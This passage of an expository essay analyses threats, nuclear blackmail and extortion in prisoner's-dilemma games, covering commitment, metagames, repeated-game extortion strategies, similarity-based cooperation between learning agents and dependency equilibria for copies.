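| Trusting soul | Cooperate | Cooperate | Defect | 0, 5 |
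| Copycat | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate | 3, 3 |
| Contrarian | Defect | Cooperate | Defect | 0, 5 |
| Bastard | Defect | Defect | Defect | 1, 1 |

Copycat is the Baron's best rule. The Countess cooperates because she gets 3 by cooperating with a copycat and 1 by defecting against him. Each player gets 3, as two exact copies would, but the Baron and the Countess don't have to resemble each other. She only has to believe that he will follow his rule, and then choose her best action against it.

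With Nuke added, the Baron has 27 rules, like the responder in the game with turns, not the nine that Armstrong states. Only nine differ in their consequences, because the Baron's answer to Nuke never changes anyone's payoff. The Countess's best reply to each of these nine gives the following payoffs, with the Baron's first.

| His answer if she cooperates | Answers Defect with Cooperate | Answers Defect with Defect | Answers Defect with Nuke |
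|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 0, 5 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Defect | 0, 5 | 1, 1 | 5, 0 |
| Nuke | 0, 5 | 1, 1 | −100, −100 |

The deterrent policy, in which the Baron cooperates with cooperators and nukes defectors, gives both players 3. But he could already get 3 by copying her. Nuke improves his payoff only if he uses the exploitative threat, which gives him 5. He adopts this rule, which Armstrong calls "nuclear blackmail".

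### What a leader can extract

Economists would call the Baron a leader and the Countess a follower. In the standard model of leadership, named after the German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, the leader commits to an action and the follower makes her best reply. Babajanyan, Melkikh and Allahverdyan (2019) point out in *Leadership scenarios in prisoner's dilemma game* that this kind of leadership is useless in the prisoner's dilemma. The leader is in the same position as the first mover in the game with turns, so both players defect, with or without Nuke.

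In an "inverse" Stackelberg game, the leader commits to a reaction rule instead of an action. The follower's guaranteed payoff is the most she can get if the leader sees her action and responds in the way that is worst for her. *Inverse Stackelberg Solutions for Games with Many Followers* (Averboukh, 2014) proves that the leader can bring about any outcome that gives her at least this payoff, and only those outcomes. He promises to play his part in the outcome he wants if she plays hers, and to respond to any other action in the way that is worst for her. The theorem assumes that if she is indifferent between two actions, she picks the one he prefers.

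In the prisoner's dilemma, the follower can guarantee herself 1 by defecting. This rules out the outcome where the leader gets 5 and she gets 0, so the best he can do is mutual cooperation. With Nuke, he can hold her to −100 whatever she does. Every outcome is now available to him, and he chooses the one that gives him 5. A much milder punishment would also work, as long as it left her with less than the 0 she gets by complying.

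These results apply to rules that assign a single reaction to each action. A leader who can randomise can exploit the follower even without Nuke, as Babajanyan and colleagues showed. Suppose he always defects if she defects, but if she cooperates, he cooperates with probability *p* and defects otherwise. The follower expects 3*p* if she cooperates and 1 if she defects, so she cooperates as long as *p* is above 1/3. The leader's expected payoff is then 5 − 2*p*. At *p* = 0.35, he expects 4.30 and she expects 1.05. As *p* falls towards 1/3, his expected payoff approaches 13/3, or about 4.33, and hers approaches 1.

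No reaction rule can give him more than 13/3. To get more than 3, he has to replace some mutual cooperation with outcomes where he alone defects, which gains him at most two-thirds of a point for every point she loses. She can lose only 2 points before she would rather defect, so he can gain at most 4/3.

Extortion therefore comes mostly from the leader's vantage. He gets 3 by copying the follower, about 4.33 by randomising the reward with well-chosen odds (Schelling's threatener randomised the punishment instead), and 5 by threatening to nuke. The nuclear threat gains him only two-thirds of a point more than randomising does, although it takes away the follower's last point.

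After the follower cooperates, the leader still has to keep his promise, even though defecting would give him 5. Babajanyan and colleagues argue that an exploitative promise is easier to sustain than a fair one, because a leader who already gets 4.33 on average gains only 0.67 by always defecting, while a copycat would gain 2. If the game is repeated, the follower can punish a broken promise by defecting in a later round. With the payoffs used here, their formula implies that she has to punish slightly more than one broken promise in five to deter the exploitative leader, but has to defect in more than one round per broken promise to deter the copycat. She also loses almost nothing by punishing the exploitative leader, because she gains so little from cooperating with him.

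The argument about average gains needs care in a single round. Whenever the die roll requires the exploitative leader to cooperate, he gains 2 points by ignoring it, as the copycat would. A small penalty is enough only if it applies to abandoning the rule altogether. If it applies only to breaking a particular promise, it must be worth more than 2 points for both the exploitative leader and the copycat.

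Babajanyan and colleagues also doubt that people would accept the worst of these deals. They compare the deals to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other can reject the proposal, leaving both with nothing. In experiments, people often reject very unequal offers. A follower who expects 1.05 from cooperating might likewise defect out of annoyance. She would lose 0.05 and the leader would lose 3.30. If she defied the nuclear threat, she would lose 100. Nuke adds little to what the leader can demand, but the follower loses far more by refusing.

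### Howard's metagames

The game theorist Nigel Howard studied reaction rules decades before Armstrong's post, in the theory of "metagames" in his 1971 book. He let one player choose a rule for reacting to the other's action, and then let the other choose a rule for reacting to that rule. He looked for Nash equilibria at each level. Calling the players the Baron and the Countess again makes his results easiest to compare with Armstrong's.

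At the first level of the ordinary dilemma, the Countess has two actions and the Baron has the four rules in the table above. In the only equilibrium, she defects and he plays bastard. If she cooperated and he played copycat, both would get 3, but this is not an equilibrium because the Baron could switch to bastard and get 5. The promise in the game with turns fails for the same reason.

At the second level, the Countess chooses an action for each of the Baron's four rules, so she has 2⁴ = 16 possible rules. Three of the 64 combinations in this 4-by-16 game are equilibria. In one, both players always defect. In the other two, the Baron is a copycat and both players cooperate. The Countess's rule in both is to cooperate with a copycat and defect against a contrarian or a bastard, and the two equilibria differ only in what she would do to a trusting soul. If the Baron switched to bastard, she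 would now defect and he would get 1 instead of 3.

One of the Countess's two cooperative rules is the list of her best replies in the table above: defect, cooperate, defect, defect. This is why the leader model reaches cooperation one level earlier. Armstrong assumes from the start that the Countess will make her best reply to whatever rule the Baron adopts, and that the Baron knows this. Howard treats the same list of replies as a strategy that the Countess has to choose, so he needs a second level to include it.

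Armstrong's assumption also leads to a single outcome, while Howard's analysis leaves mutual defection as a third equilibrium. In *Prisoner's dilemma*, Howard (1976) found that cooperation was an equilibrium in a more general version as well, but called the solution descriptive, not normative. He showed that cooperation can be stable, but not that a rational player should choose it. Babajanyan and colleagues are more critical and consider the second level convoluted and dependent on hidden assumptions.

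Some people saw metagames as an alternative to reasoning from symmetry. J. V. Howard (1988) reports that the game theorist Anatol Rapoport made an argument like Hofstadter's in 1966. Rapoport did not press it strongly, and later supported Nigel Howard's analysis, which does not require the players to be alike.

In the nuclear game, Howard's approach and Armstrong's lead to different conclusions. Nuclear blackmail is already an equilibrium at the first level, as the analysis of the game with turns showed. At the second level, the Countess can choose to cooperate with a copycat and defect against every other rule, including nuclear blackmail. The Baron then gets 3 by being a copycat and at most 1 by doing anything else, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium again. This equilibrium requires her to defect against blackmail, even though she would lose 100 points if he tried it. Armstrong's Countess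 cannot adopt this strategy, because she always makes her best reply.

### Who gets to be the Baron

The discussion under Armstrong's post opens with a reader asking *What's to stop the Countess from having precommitted to never respond to blackmail?* Suppose she never pays, whatever rule the Baron adopts. If he reads her code before he chooses a rule, he will expect −100 from blackmail and 0 from not-a-word, so he will leave her alone and she will get 0 instead of −10. But if he commits to blackmail without reading it, they both get −100.

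One commenter replied that whoever commits first wins, so if the Baron is already bound to reveal the affair unless the Countess pays, she gains nothing by resolving not to pay. Another objected that a program cannot commit first or second, because its code already determines what it will do in every situation, including when it learns of someone else's commitment. A third view is that a player wins if she can make her opponent learn of her commitment before the opponent has made one.

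Yudkowsky thought Armstrong had overstated the result. He wrote that the Countess could decide not to pay, and that he was claiming only that a Countess with a particular design was open to blackmail. Armstrong agreed that he had been listing the conditions under which the threat works. Yudkowsky tentatively proposed responding to offers but not to threats, though another commenter noted that nobody yet had a decision algorithm that reliably did this.

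Another commenter complained that Armstrong had "assumed away almost all of the difficult parts of the problem". The model assumes credible commitment, which the commenter thought was an even greater problem for the nuclear version. The objection certainly applies to a human Baron, because his threat fails the test of subgame perfection. The model also leaves out the risk of defiance. With these payoffs, blackmail is better than silence only if the Countess refuses less than one time in 11.

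Programs may avoid part of this problem, because the code the Countess reads can be the same code that later carries out the threat. But one commenter pointed out that the Baron could rewrite his program and destroy the original. He would have no reason to do this if he expected a wise Countess to refuse to pay anyway. Another commenter thought she should care about the original program, which contained the Baron's strategy, and treat the new one only as evidence about it.

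The Baron and the Countess cannot both have the vantage. Armstrong originally argued that if the Countess also used conditional rules, they would model each other forever. He later replaced this argument because it applied only to certain naive programs. He argued instead that if each player makes their response depend on what the other does, they cannot both be right in thinking that the other player treats their decision as fixed.

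In *Conditional strategy equilibrium*, Bastianello and Ismail (2021) describe another difficulty, which arises even if nobody is trying to predict anyone. Suppose one person will go on holiday exactly when a second person goes, and the second will go exactly when the first stays at home. No pair of actions is consistent with both rules. If instead each will go exactly when the other does, they could both go or both stay at home, and the rules don't determine which.

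Bastianello and Ismail's basic solution gives both players the worst payoff in the game if their rules don't determine an outcome. They prove that, with two players, an outcome can be an equilibrium if and only if each player gets at least the payoff they can guarantee themselves. In the nuclear game that payoff is −100, so every outcome in the table can be an equilibrium. The theory therefore no longer predicts a particular outcome, as it did when only the Baron could choose a rule and the prediction was 5 for him and 0 for the other player.

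The payoffs don't determine who gets the vantage either. One commenter noted that revelation would hurt the Baron and the Countess equally, so after paying him she could blackmail him in turn and get her money back. He could then do the same to her, and so on, and the only result would be lost time. Another asked whether anything besides the model's assumptions stopped the Countess from doing the Baron's calculation herself, and expected an arms race of commitments.

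Armstrong replied to Yudkowsky that a Countess who really treats the Baron's choice as fixed cannot stop doing so, because if she could, she would not really be treating it as fixed. This is true by definition, but it leaves open which of two players would start out treating the other's choice as fixed. The Baron's program first checks that the other player will treat his rule as fixed, and it has no instructions for what to do if the check fails.

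## Threatening an exact or near copy

The Baron's check fails against a copy of himself because the copy is choosing a rule too. If both adopt nuclear blackmail anyway, each has decided how to respond to the other's action, but neither has chosen an action.

### A rule played against itself

If the players predict each other correctly, they can end up only at a consistent pair of actions, meaning a pair in which each action is the answer to the other.

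A player who follows the nuclear blackmail rule answers Cooperate with Defect, and answers either Defect or Nuke with Nuke. If both players follow this rule, the only consistent outcome is that both nuke. If one cooperated, the other would defect, and the rule would then require the first to nuke. If one defected, the other would nuke, and the first would again have to nuke. A player using the rule therefore gets −100 against a copy, compared with 5 against the Countess.

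Suppose both players follow a deterrent rule under which they answer Cooperate with Cooperate, Defect with Nuke, and Nuke with Cooperate. Mutual cooperation is the only pair of moves consistent with this rule, and it gives each player 3. If one player defects, the other nukes, but the rule then requires the first to cooperate. If one player nukes, the other cooperates, and the rule again requires the first to cooperate. Answering Nuke with Cooperate does not reduce a player's payoff, odd as it looks, because both players have already lost everything.

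| Rule | Answer to Cooperate | Answer to Defect | Answer to Nuke | Consistent pairs against itself | Payoff to each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear blackmail | Defect | Nuke | Nuke | Both nuke | −100 |
| Blackmail with a softer last answer | Defect | Nuke | Cooperate | None | Undetermined |
| Deterrent | Cooperate | Nuke | Cooperate | Both cooperate | 3 |
| Deterrent that nukes back | Cooperate | Nuke | Nuke | Both cooperate, or both nuke | 3 or −100 |
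| Copycat | Cooperate | Defect | Nuke | Any matching pair | 3, 1 or −100 |
| Always defect | Defect | Defect | Defect | Both defect | 1 |

How a player answers Nuke made no difference when the Baron faced a follower, but it does here. A deterrer who answers Nuke with Nuke adds a second consistent pair, in which each player nukes because the other does. A blackmailer can't make his threat work by changing his answer to Nuke. If he answers it with Cooperate, no pair is consistent. If he answers it with Defect, the only consistent pairs have one player defecting and the other nuking, which is just as ruinous.

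Only three of the 27 rules, including the deterrent rule, have mutual cooperation as their sole consistent pair. The other two answer Defect with Cooperate, so anyone who defects can exploit them. The deterrent rule is therefore the only one that guarantees cooperation with a copy without rewarding defection.

The exploitative threat fails because it is meant to make one player cooperate while the other defects. Exact copies with the same inputs cannot act differently in this way, although copies who learn that they have different roles might. The deterrent threat is meant to produce an outcome in which both players do the same thing, so both can get what they want and neither has to carry out the punishment.

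Consistency is still a weak guide to what players will do. There may be several consistent outcomes or none, as with Bastianello and Ismail's holiday plans. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues conclude that looking for consistent outcomes isn't an algorithm a player could run. Even with the deterrent rule, which has exactly one consistent outcome, the players still need a way to find it. This becomes a practical problem when the players are programs that read each other's code.

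### Threaten or yield

It is simpler to treat the rule itself as the choice. Each player either threatens, by committing to nuclear blackmail, or yields, by complying if the other player threatens and cooperating otherwise.

| Own choice | Other yields | Other threatens |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Threaten | 5, 0 | −100, −100 |

For players who choose independently, this is a version of Chicken, named after the dare in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Slantchev's crisis game has the same structure, with two equilibria in which one player threatens and the other yields. Because the payoffs are symmetric, the players can't tell from them which of the two to expect.

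In another equilibrium, both players randomise. If the other player threatens with probability *t*, the expected payoff is 5 − 105*t* for threatening and 3 − 3*t* for yielding. These are equal when *t* is 1/51, or just under 2 per cent. If both players threaten with that probability, each has an expected payoff of about 2.94, and they destroy each other about once in 2,600 games.

Superrational players never threaten. If they all have to settle on the same choice, they compare 3 with −100. They might also consider settling on the same probability *t* of threatening and then rolling separate dice. The expected payoff to each would be

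3(1 − *t*)² + 5*t*(1 − *t*) − 100*t*² = 3 − *t* − 102*t*²,

which falls as soon as *t* rises above zero. Tossing a shared coin to decide who threatens would not help either, since each player would expect 2.5.

This result assumes that two players who both yield will then cooperate and get 3 each. If they would instead both defect and get 1 each, an outcome where only one player threatens would be worth 5 points in total, against 2 for mutual yielding, so a small risk of threats would be worth taking. With separate dice, the best threat probability for both players to use is 3/208, about 1.4 per cent, which raises each player's expected payoff from 1 to 1.02. Superrational players who can reason their way out of threats should also be able to reason their way to cooperation, so 3 is the natural figure for them. It is harder to justify for independent players, who have no obvious reason to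 cooperate once nobody is threatening them.

### Extortion in the repeated game

A milder kind of exploitation shows the same pattern. In *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, Press and Dyson (2012) found strategies that let one player in a repeated game impose an unfair division of the gains, whatever the other does.

A player's surplus is her average payoff per round minus 1, the payoff from mutual defection. The extortioner picks a factor χ greater than 1, and her strategy ensures that her surplus is χ times her opponent's. Her opponent can raise his payoff only by raising hers even more. His best response is to cooperate in every round.

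The extortioner needs to remember only the previous round. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2012) gives general formulas for these strategies. In one of these strategies, with the payoffs used here and χ = 3, she cooperates with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after a round in which only she cooperated, 7/26 after one in which only she defected, and 0 after mutual defection. An opponent who always cooperates then averages 1.91 per round, while she averages 3.73. As χ grows, these payoffs approach 1 and 13/3, which is also the limit for the leader who randomised his reward to the follower.

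Against another extortioner, the strategy gains nothing. If *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the two players' surpluses and both use the factor χ, then

*s*₁ = χ*s*₂ and *s*₂ = χ*s*₁,

so *s*₁ = χ²*s*₁, and since χ is greater than 1, both surpluses must be zero.

The same holds if the players use different factors. It also follows from the strategy itself, because both extortioners eventually defect in the same round and neither cooperates again. Each averages 1, whereas two copycats who started by cooperating would average 3. Players who extort a copy therefore lose their gains from cooperation, while players who make a nuclear threat against one lose everything.

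Hilbe and colleagues studied whether extortion would survive in an evolving population. A successful strategy spreads and so meets itself more often, but extortioners do badly against each other. The researchers used a simple form of the dilemma, in which cooperating lowers a player's own payoff and raises the other's by more, and compared extortion with four familiar strategies: always cooperate, always defect, copy the opponent's last move, and "win-stay, lose-shift", which cooperates if both players made the same move in the previous round and defects otherwise. No Nash equilibrium among the five includes extortion.

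They then simulated populations in which individuals imitate successful strategies and occasionally try new ones. Extortioners were never the most common type, but they often helped cooperation get started. Extortioners do as well as defectors in a population of defectors, so they can spread there by chance. Once defectors are rare, the win-stay, lose-shift strategy can take over. When the simulation allowed every strategy with a one-round memory, extortion prospered only in populations of about ten or fewer. In a group that small, a player can succeed by doing better than its opponent, even if both do badly. *Evolution of extortion in structured populations* (Szolnoki and Perc, 2014) also describes extortion as unstable once imitation has made it widespread.

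Extortion did much better when Hilbe and colleagues separated the players into two populations, such as hosts and the microbes living inside them. Hosts meet only microbes, so extortionate hosts never face each other, even as they become more common. If the two populations evolved at the same rate, neither managed to extort the other. If the microbes evolved faster, they adapted to whatever the hosts did, which gave the slower-evolving hosts something like the Baron's advantage. The hosts eventually took more than 90 per cent of the surplus on average.

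Extortion can also work against people. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports laboratory experiments in which people played against computer strategies. When the game went on for long enough and the subjects knew they were playing a computer, the extortionate strategies earned more than the generous ones. More than half of the extortioners ended with a higher average payoff than mutual cooperation would have given.

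These results limit the argument from likeness, which gives a player a reason not to exploit her copies but no reason not to exploit anyone else. Hilbe and colleagues mention work by Adami and Hintze on strategies that extort only opponents who lack a particular tag. A player who could tell copies from strangers might similarly cooperate with the copies and threaten the strangers.

### Copies that sometimes differ

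Now suppose that the other player is a near copy, who makes the same choice with probability *q*, whichever choice it is. In the ordinary dilemma, cooperating has the higher conditional expected payoff if *q* is above 5/7. In the game of threats, yielding has a conditional expected payoff of 3*q*, and threatening has one of

5(1 − *q*) − 100*q* = 5 − 105*q*.

Threatening is better only if *q* is below 5/108, or about 4.6 per cent. More generally, if mutual threats give each player a payoff of −*L*, threatening is better only if *q* is below 5/(8 + *L*). As a check, setting *L* to −1 makes mutual threats worth 1, which restores the ordinary dilemma. The formula then gives 5/7 again.

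Cooperation is worthwhile only with a fairly good copy, but threatening is unattractive even when the other player hardly resembles you. If the other player is equally likely to match your choice or not, yielding is worth 1.5 and threatening is worth −47.5. Threatening is worth so much less mainly because the other player might threaten too, which would be ruinous for both.

An opponent at the threshold of 5/108 would be strange, because a player who matches one's choice less than 5 per cent of the time nearly always threatens those who yield and yields to those who threaten. A more natural assumption is that the opponent is an exact copy with probability *s* and otherwise somebody who always yields. Yielding is then worth 3 for certain, and threatening is worth 5 − 105*s* on average, so threatening is better only if *s* is below 2/105, or about 1.9 per cent.

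That is still a small chance, but it shows how likeness could fail to protect anyone. In a population where almost everyone yields, a player who thought that only one opponent in a hundred was her copy would expect 3.95 from threatening. She would need a much higher chance of meeting a copy for cooperation to be better in the ordinary dilemma. That chance would have to be more than a third if the others always defect, and more than half if they always cooperate.

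An evidential reasoner takes *q* to be the probability that the other player will threaten, given that she is about to make a threat. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, give the example of an AI system whose opponent went through the same training procedure on similar data. If the system finds itself inclined to cooperate, this is some evidence that its opponent will cooperate too.

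A causal reasoner may accept all these correlations and still reject the calculation. Since her choice does not affect the other player's, she uses the same probability of a threat to evaluate both options. Unlike the ordinary dilemma, the game of threats has no dominant choice, so she should threaten if she thinks the probability that the other player will threaten is below 1/51, and yield if she thinks it is above.

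Against an exact copy, this makes her decision unstable. If she is confident that the copy will yield, she decides to threaten, but then realises that the copy is deciding the same thing for the same reason. She now expects a threat, so she decides to yield, and realises that the copy is doing that too. Her reasoning settles only when she thinks that each of them will threaten with probability 1/51, because she is then indifferent between her options.

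If the copies then roll separate dice, each can expect the 2.94 of the ordinary mixed equilibrium. But an exact copy may also have the same random numbers. In that case both threaten in one game out of 51 and both yield in the rest, so each averages 50/51, or about 0.98. The causal reasoner doesn't account for this, because she still gives the other player a 50 in 51 chance of yielding when she evaluates a threat. An evidential reasoner who knew about the shared numbers would never threaten.

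Designers who have chosen one of these theories may still find it hard to build an agent that follows it. Conitzer and Oesterheld report that one common type of learning algorithm, which estimates the value of each action from experience and favours the better ones, tends to behave like a causal reasoner, while other methods lead to cooperation with an exact copy. They conclude that philosophical decision theory offers little guidance on how to design such agents.

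### Letting players see how similar they are

A player usually has to guess how similar her opponent is. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, studied what happens if she receives a measurement instead. In their model, two people each submit a policy to play on their behalf. Each policy observes a single number indicating how different the two policies are, then chooses an action.

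Their simplest example is a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Each person chooses a threshold for her policy. The observed difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each policy. A policy cooperates if its observed difference is no greater than its threshold and defects otherwise. If the thresholds are 1/2 and 3/4, for example, the gap is 1/4, so the first policy cooperates with probability 1/4 and the second with probability 1/2.

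If both people choose a threshold of 1, the gap is zero and both policies always cooperate. Suppose one person lowers her threshold by a small amount *d*. The observed difference is then larger, which makes the other policy defect with probability *d*. Her own policy is also stricter, so it defects with probability 2*d*. She gains 1 point whenever hers defects and loses 3 whenever the other does, so her expected payoff falls from 3 to 3 − *d*. Mutual cooperation is therefore a Nash equilibrium between the people who choose the policies.

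A causal reasoner has no objection to this argument, because changing a policy changes the measurement, which affects what the other policy does. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that looking at the choice from the designer's side avoids the philosophical dispute about what the agent itself should do.

The result depends on the payoffs. If a lone defector gets 5, as in the main example, a person facing a threshold of 1 does better by lowering her own to, say, 3/4, which gives her an expected payoff of 3.125. With this kind of random error, the highest threshold that both people can choose in equilibrium is 2/3. Each policy then cooperates two-thirds of the time, and each person expects about 2.56. A larger temptation to defect again requires a better match between the players, or in this case a more revealing measurement.

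The measurement also has to depend on the policies themselves. Biologists and economists have simulated populations whose members recognise each other by arbitrary tags, and cooperation sometimes survives for a while. But if two people can each choose a tag independently of their policy, each can display the cooperative tag and still defect. Oesterheld and colleagues note that both policies then defect in every equilibrium.

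They also tested whether learning systems could find cooperative policies without a designer working them out. They built a more complicated dilemma in which each action is a mathematical function, and a player cooperates more the closer her function is to a particular target. Each player got −1 if both cooperated fully and −5 if both defected fully. They trained two neural networks in turn, each to get the best payoff against the other's current policy.

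Networks that started from random settings never learned to cooperate. In all 26 runs, at least one player ended below −5, and the average payoff was −5.26. According to the researchers, this happens because neither network has a reason to be the first to adopt the policy "cooperate with similar policies". That policy is the best response to a policy of the same kind, but defecting is better against almost anything else.

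In another 28 runs, the researchers first trained each network to do well against copies of itself and against randomly generated opponents. This taught the networks to cooperate when the observed difference was low and defect when it was high. After the networks then trained against each other, 26 of the 28 pairs still cooperated to some extent. The average payoff over all 28 runs was about −2.77, a little closer to full cooperation than to full defection, and the two players' payoffs typically differed by only about 0.04.

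This is good evidence that such equilibria exist and that a learning system can remain near one. It is weaker evidence that learning systems will find them unaided, since the first stage of training put the basic policy in place. The networks also cooperated almost fully after that stage, but much of that cooperation disappeared as they trained against each other. The researchers tried another method, in which each player accounts for the other's learning. It sometimes led to cooperation without the first stage, but even its most successful settings produced stable cooperation in only 5 out of 20 runs.

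The theory also gives less reason for optimism about threats than about simple cooperation. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, with a suitable measure of difference, any outcome that gives both players at least their minmax value can be an equilibrium. As in Bastianello and Ismail's theory, every outcome of the nuclear game can therefore be an equilibrium, including an outcome where one player gets 5 and the other gets 0.

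A second theorem rules out such unfair results in some symmetric games. The similarity measure must meet certain conditions, including that no policy looks more similar to a given policy than its own copy does. Both players then get the same payoff in any equilibrium, unless another equilibrium would make one player better off without making the other worse off. The proof relies on the worse-off player being able to submit a copy of her opponent's policy. But the theorem applies only when each player's action adds a fixed amount to each payoff, regardless of what the other player does. The nuclear game doesn't meet this condition, because one player's Nuke wipes out the effect of the other's action. A victim who copies the threatener's policy may get −100 instead of 0.

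### Whether a copy could deviate

The British game theorist Ken Binmore was not persuaded by arguments from symmetry. In a passage from the 1980s that Barasz and colleagues quote, he argued that a player must be able to deal with opponents who reason differently from her. Otherwise, he wrote, rational players may end up like the "unlucky" bridge expert, who loses but explains that his play would have won if the others had played correctly. Binmore thought rational behaviour should include the ability to exploit bad play, and considered cooperation in the one-off dilemma irrational.

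His point can be used against the superrational argument. Two rational players may well make the same choice, but they do so because each has worked out what is rational. To work this out, a player has to ask what would happen if she chose differently and the other player's choice stayed the same. In the game of threats, a player who expects the other to yield would get 5 by threatening. She cannot dismiss this possibility by arguing that rational players choose alike, because she is still trying to establish what a rational player would choose. Symmetry implies at most that neither player will deviate, and both remain able to.

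This is a serious objection to Hofstadter, whose players are separate people and might make a mistake or change their minds. It is weaker when the players are exact copies. If both run the same deterministic program on the same inputs, they produce the same output. One could threaten without the other only if their programs or inputs differed or one of them malfunctioned, so someone who considers deviating alone is considering a different game.

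But if the program in fact yields, determinism rules out mutual threats as well as the lopsided outcomes, leaving only mutual yielding. So a player who compares 3 with −100 is still comparing an outcome that will happen with one that cannot. She can infer from determinism that the choices will match, but not which impossible alternative she should imagine. A functional decision theorist imagines the program producing a different output in both places, while a causal decision theorist imagines a different act in only one. They therefore still disagree when the copy is exact.

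That dispute matters less in the game of threats than in the ordinary dilemma, where superrational players get 3 each and independent players get 1. In the game of threats, superrational players never threaten, and independent players in the mixed equilibrium threaten less than 2 per cent of the time, which lowers their expected payoff from 3 to 2.94. Binmore's player would be most dangerous if she had reason to expect the other player to yield, but a copy who reasons as she does gives her no such reason.

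### Dependency equilibria

The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn looked for a way to allow for connected choices without assuming that the players must match. In *Dependency Equilibria* (2007), he says he had the idea 24 years earlier but put it aside because he doubted that it made sense.

A Nash equilibrium treats the players' choices as independent. Spohn instead allows any probability distribution over pairs of actions, so one player's choice may be informative about the other's. Each player calculates the expected payoff of an action using the probabilities conditional on that action. The distribution is a dependency equilibrium if, for each player, every action that has positive probability gives at least as high a conditional expected payoff as any other action. If the choices are independent, this reduces to a Nash equilibrium.

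Suppose that each player in the ordinary dilemma cooperates with probability *x*. In equilibrium, cooperating and defecting must have the same conditional expected payoff. With the payoffs used here, the other player must cooperate with probability (1 + 3*x*)/(3 + *x*) if a player cooperates, and with probability 2*x*/(3 + *x*) if that player defects. When *x* is 1/2, these probabilities are 5/7 and 2/7, so the players' choices match with probability 5/7, which is the earlier threshold at which an evidential reasoner is indifferent. As *x* rises from 0 to 1, the equilibria run from mutual defection to mutual cooperation, and the expected payoff rises from 1 to 3.

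Under mutual cooperation, nobody ever defects, so it is unclear what the probabilities conditional on defection should be. Spohn handles this by treating mutual cooperation as the limit of cases where every pair of actions has at least a small chance of occurring. It is an equilibrium if each player thinks the other would cooperate with probability at most 1/2 if she herself defected.

Spohn also proves that if a pair of actions is at least as good for both players as some Nash equilibrium, it is a dependency equilibrium. In the game of threats, mutual yielding gives each player 3, which is better than the 2.94 of the mixed equilibrium, so mutual yielding is a dependency equilibrium. To support it, each player needs to believe only that if she threatened, the other would threaten with probability at least 2/105. This is the same figure as before, but the players no longer have to be exact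 copies.

Mutual threats are not a dependency equilibrium. Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus prove in *Dependency Equilibria* that no such equilibrium can give a player less than she could guarantee herself by choosing an action in advance. In the game of threats, she can guarantee herself 0 by yielding, and mutual threats give her less than that.

Game theorists already had another way to connect the players' choices, the correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. It works as if a mediator picked a pair of actions at random and privately told each player her part. Each player must want to follow her advice, given what it reveals about the other player's. In the game of threats, the mediator could recommend mutual yielding with probability 50/52 and each outcome in which only one player threatens with probability 1/52. A player told to yield then knows there is a 1 in 51 chance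 that the other will threaten, which is just enough to stop her from threatening. Each player's expected payoff is about 2.98.

The mediator cannot recommend mutual yielding every time, because a player who was certain that the other would yield would threaten. In a correlated equilibrium, a player who considers ignoring the mediator assumes that the other's action stays the same, whereas in a dependency equilibrium she assumes that it may vary with hers. Mutual defection is therefore the only correlated equilibrium of the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, while mutual cooperation is also a dependency equilibrium.

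The obvious objection is that neither player can affect the other, and Spohn admits that his equilibria look like "causal nonsense". He replies that two events can be correlated because they have a common cause. A player's choice results from her beliefs and desires, which may have developed together with the other player's. The later paper gives the example of the prisoners in the original story, who have committed crimes together for years and had many occasions to form connected beliefs. They need not give up those beliefs when the police separate them.

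A causal theorist can answer that a decision should be treated as an intervention, which cuts the connection between the act and its earlier causes. A player who treats her choice this way has no reason to use the correlation. Spohn and colleagues think this misdescribes choice. In their view, the player's picture of her situation causes her act, so a complete account has to include whatever caused that picture.

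Spohn agrees that cooperation can be rational, but thinks the argument from symmetry reaches that conclusion too quickly. If two players in the same situation must act the same way, they could both cooperate, but they could equally both defect. The argument also requires the players to be in the same situation, while dependency equilibria do not.

Spohn also allows players to deviate. In the 2007 paper, they are free to break the connection between their choices, in which case they defect. In the later paper, a player can likewise depart from her rational principles, but he says she does so to her own detriment. Binmore would presumably ask why, since if the other player's cooperation is fixed by then, she gets 5 instead of 3 by defecting. Spohn has to answer that a player about to defect should no longer expect the other to cooperate, which is the same evidential step that causal theorists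 reject. He has given that step a precise equilibrium theory and a possible causal background, but he has not shown that a causal theorist must accept it.

Dependency equilibria are also too permissive to settle the nuclear game when all three actions are available. Mutual nuking is a Nash equilibrium, so it is also a dependency equilibrium. Spohn and colleagues prove that any outcome at least as good for both players as some dependency equilibrium is also a dependency equilibrium. No outcome in the table is worse for either player than the −100 from mutual nuking, so they all qualify. Spohn and colleagues acknowledge that choosing among equilibria looks even more pressing for their theory than for Nash's. One could add a rule that players choose an equilibrium only if no other equilibrium is better for one player without being worse for the other. They say this makes cooperation rationally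 necessary in the ordinary dilemma. In the nuclear game, it still allows mutual cooperation and both outcomes where one player exploits the other.

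## Copies in different roles

Blackmail usually starts from unequal positions, like those of the Baron and the Countess. Two copies could be in such positions if one received the input "leader" and the other the input "follower". The procedure they share can give different answers to different inputs.

"Threaten as leader, comply as follower" is a single policy, and two copies can both follow it exactly. In the nuclear game, one of them then gets 5 and the other gets 0, an outcome that exact copies without roles couldn't reach. When copies have roles, their likeness guarantees only that they have the same policy, and doesn't determine which policy they should have.

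### Matching and mismatching

A LessWrong post, *Identifiability Problem for Superrational Decision Theories*, uses two games in which each player picks heads or tails to show how much copies depend on their inputs. In the first, both win a point if their picks match, so exact copies always win. In the second, both win a point if their picks differ, so exact copies always lose unless they can randomise. If each picks heads with probability *h*, using separate coins, their picks differ with probability 2*h*(1 − *h*), which is at most 1/2. If their random numbers are also the same, they lose every time.

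In standard game theory these two games are the same, because swapping the names of one player's options turns the first game into the second. Two strangers who pick at random win half the time in either game. According to the post, the copies reason correctly in each game, so a change of names can affect what rational players achieve.

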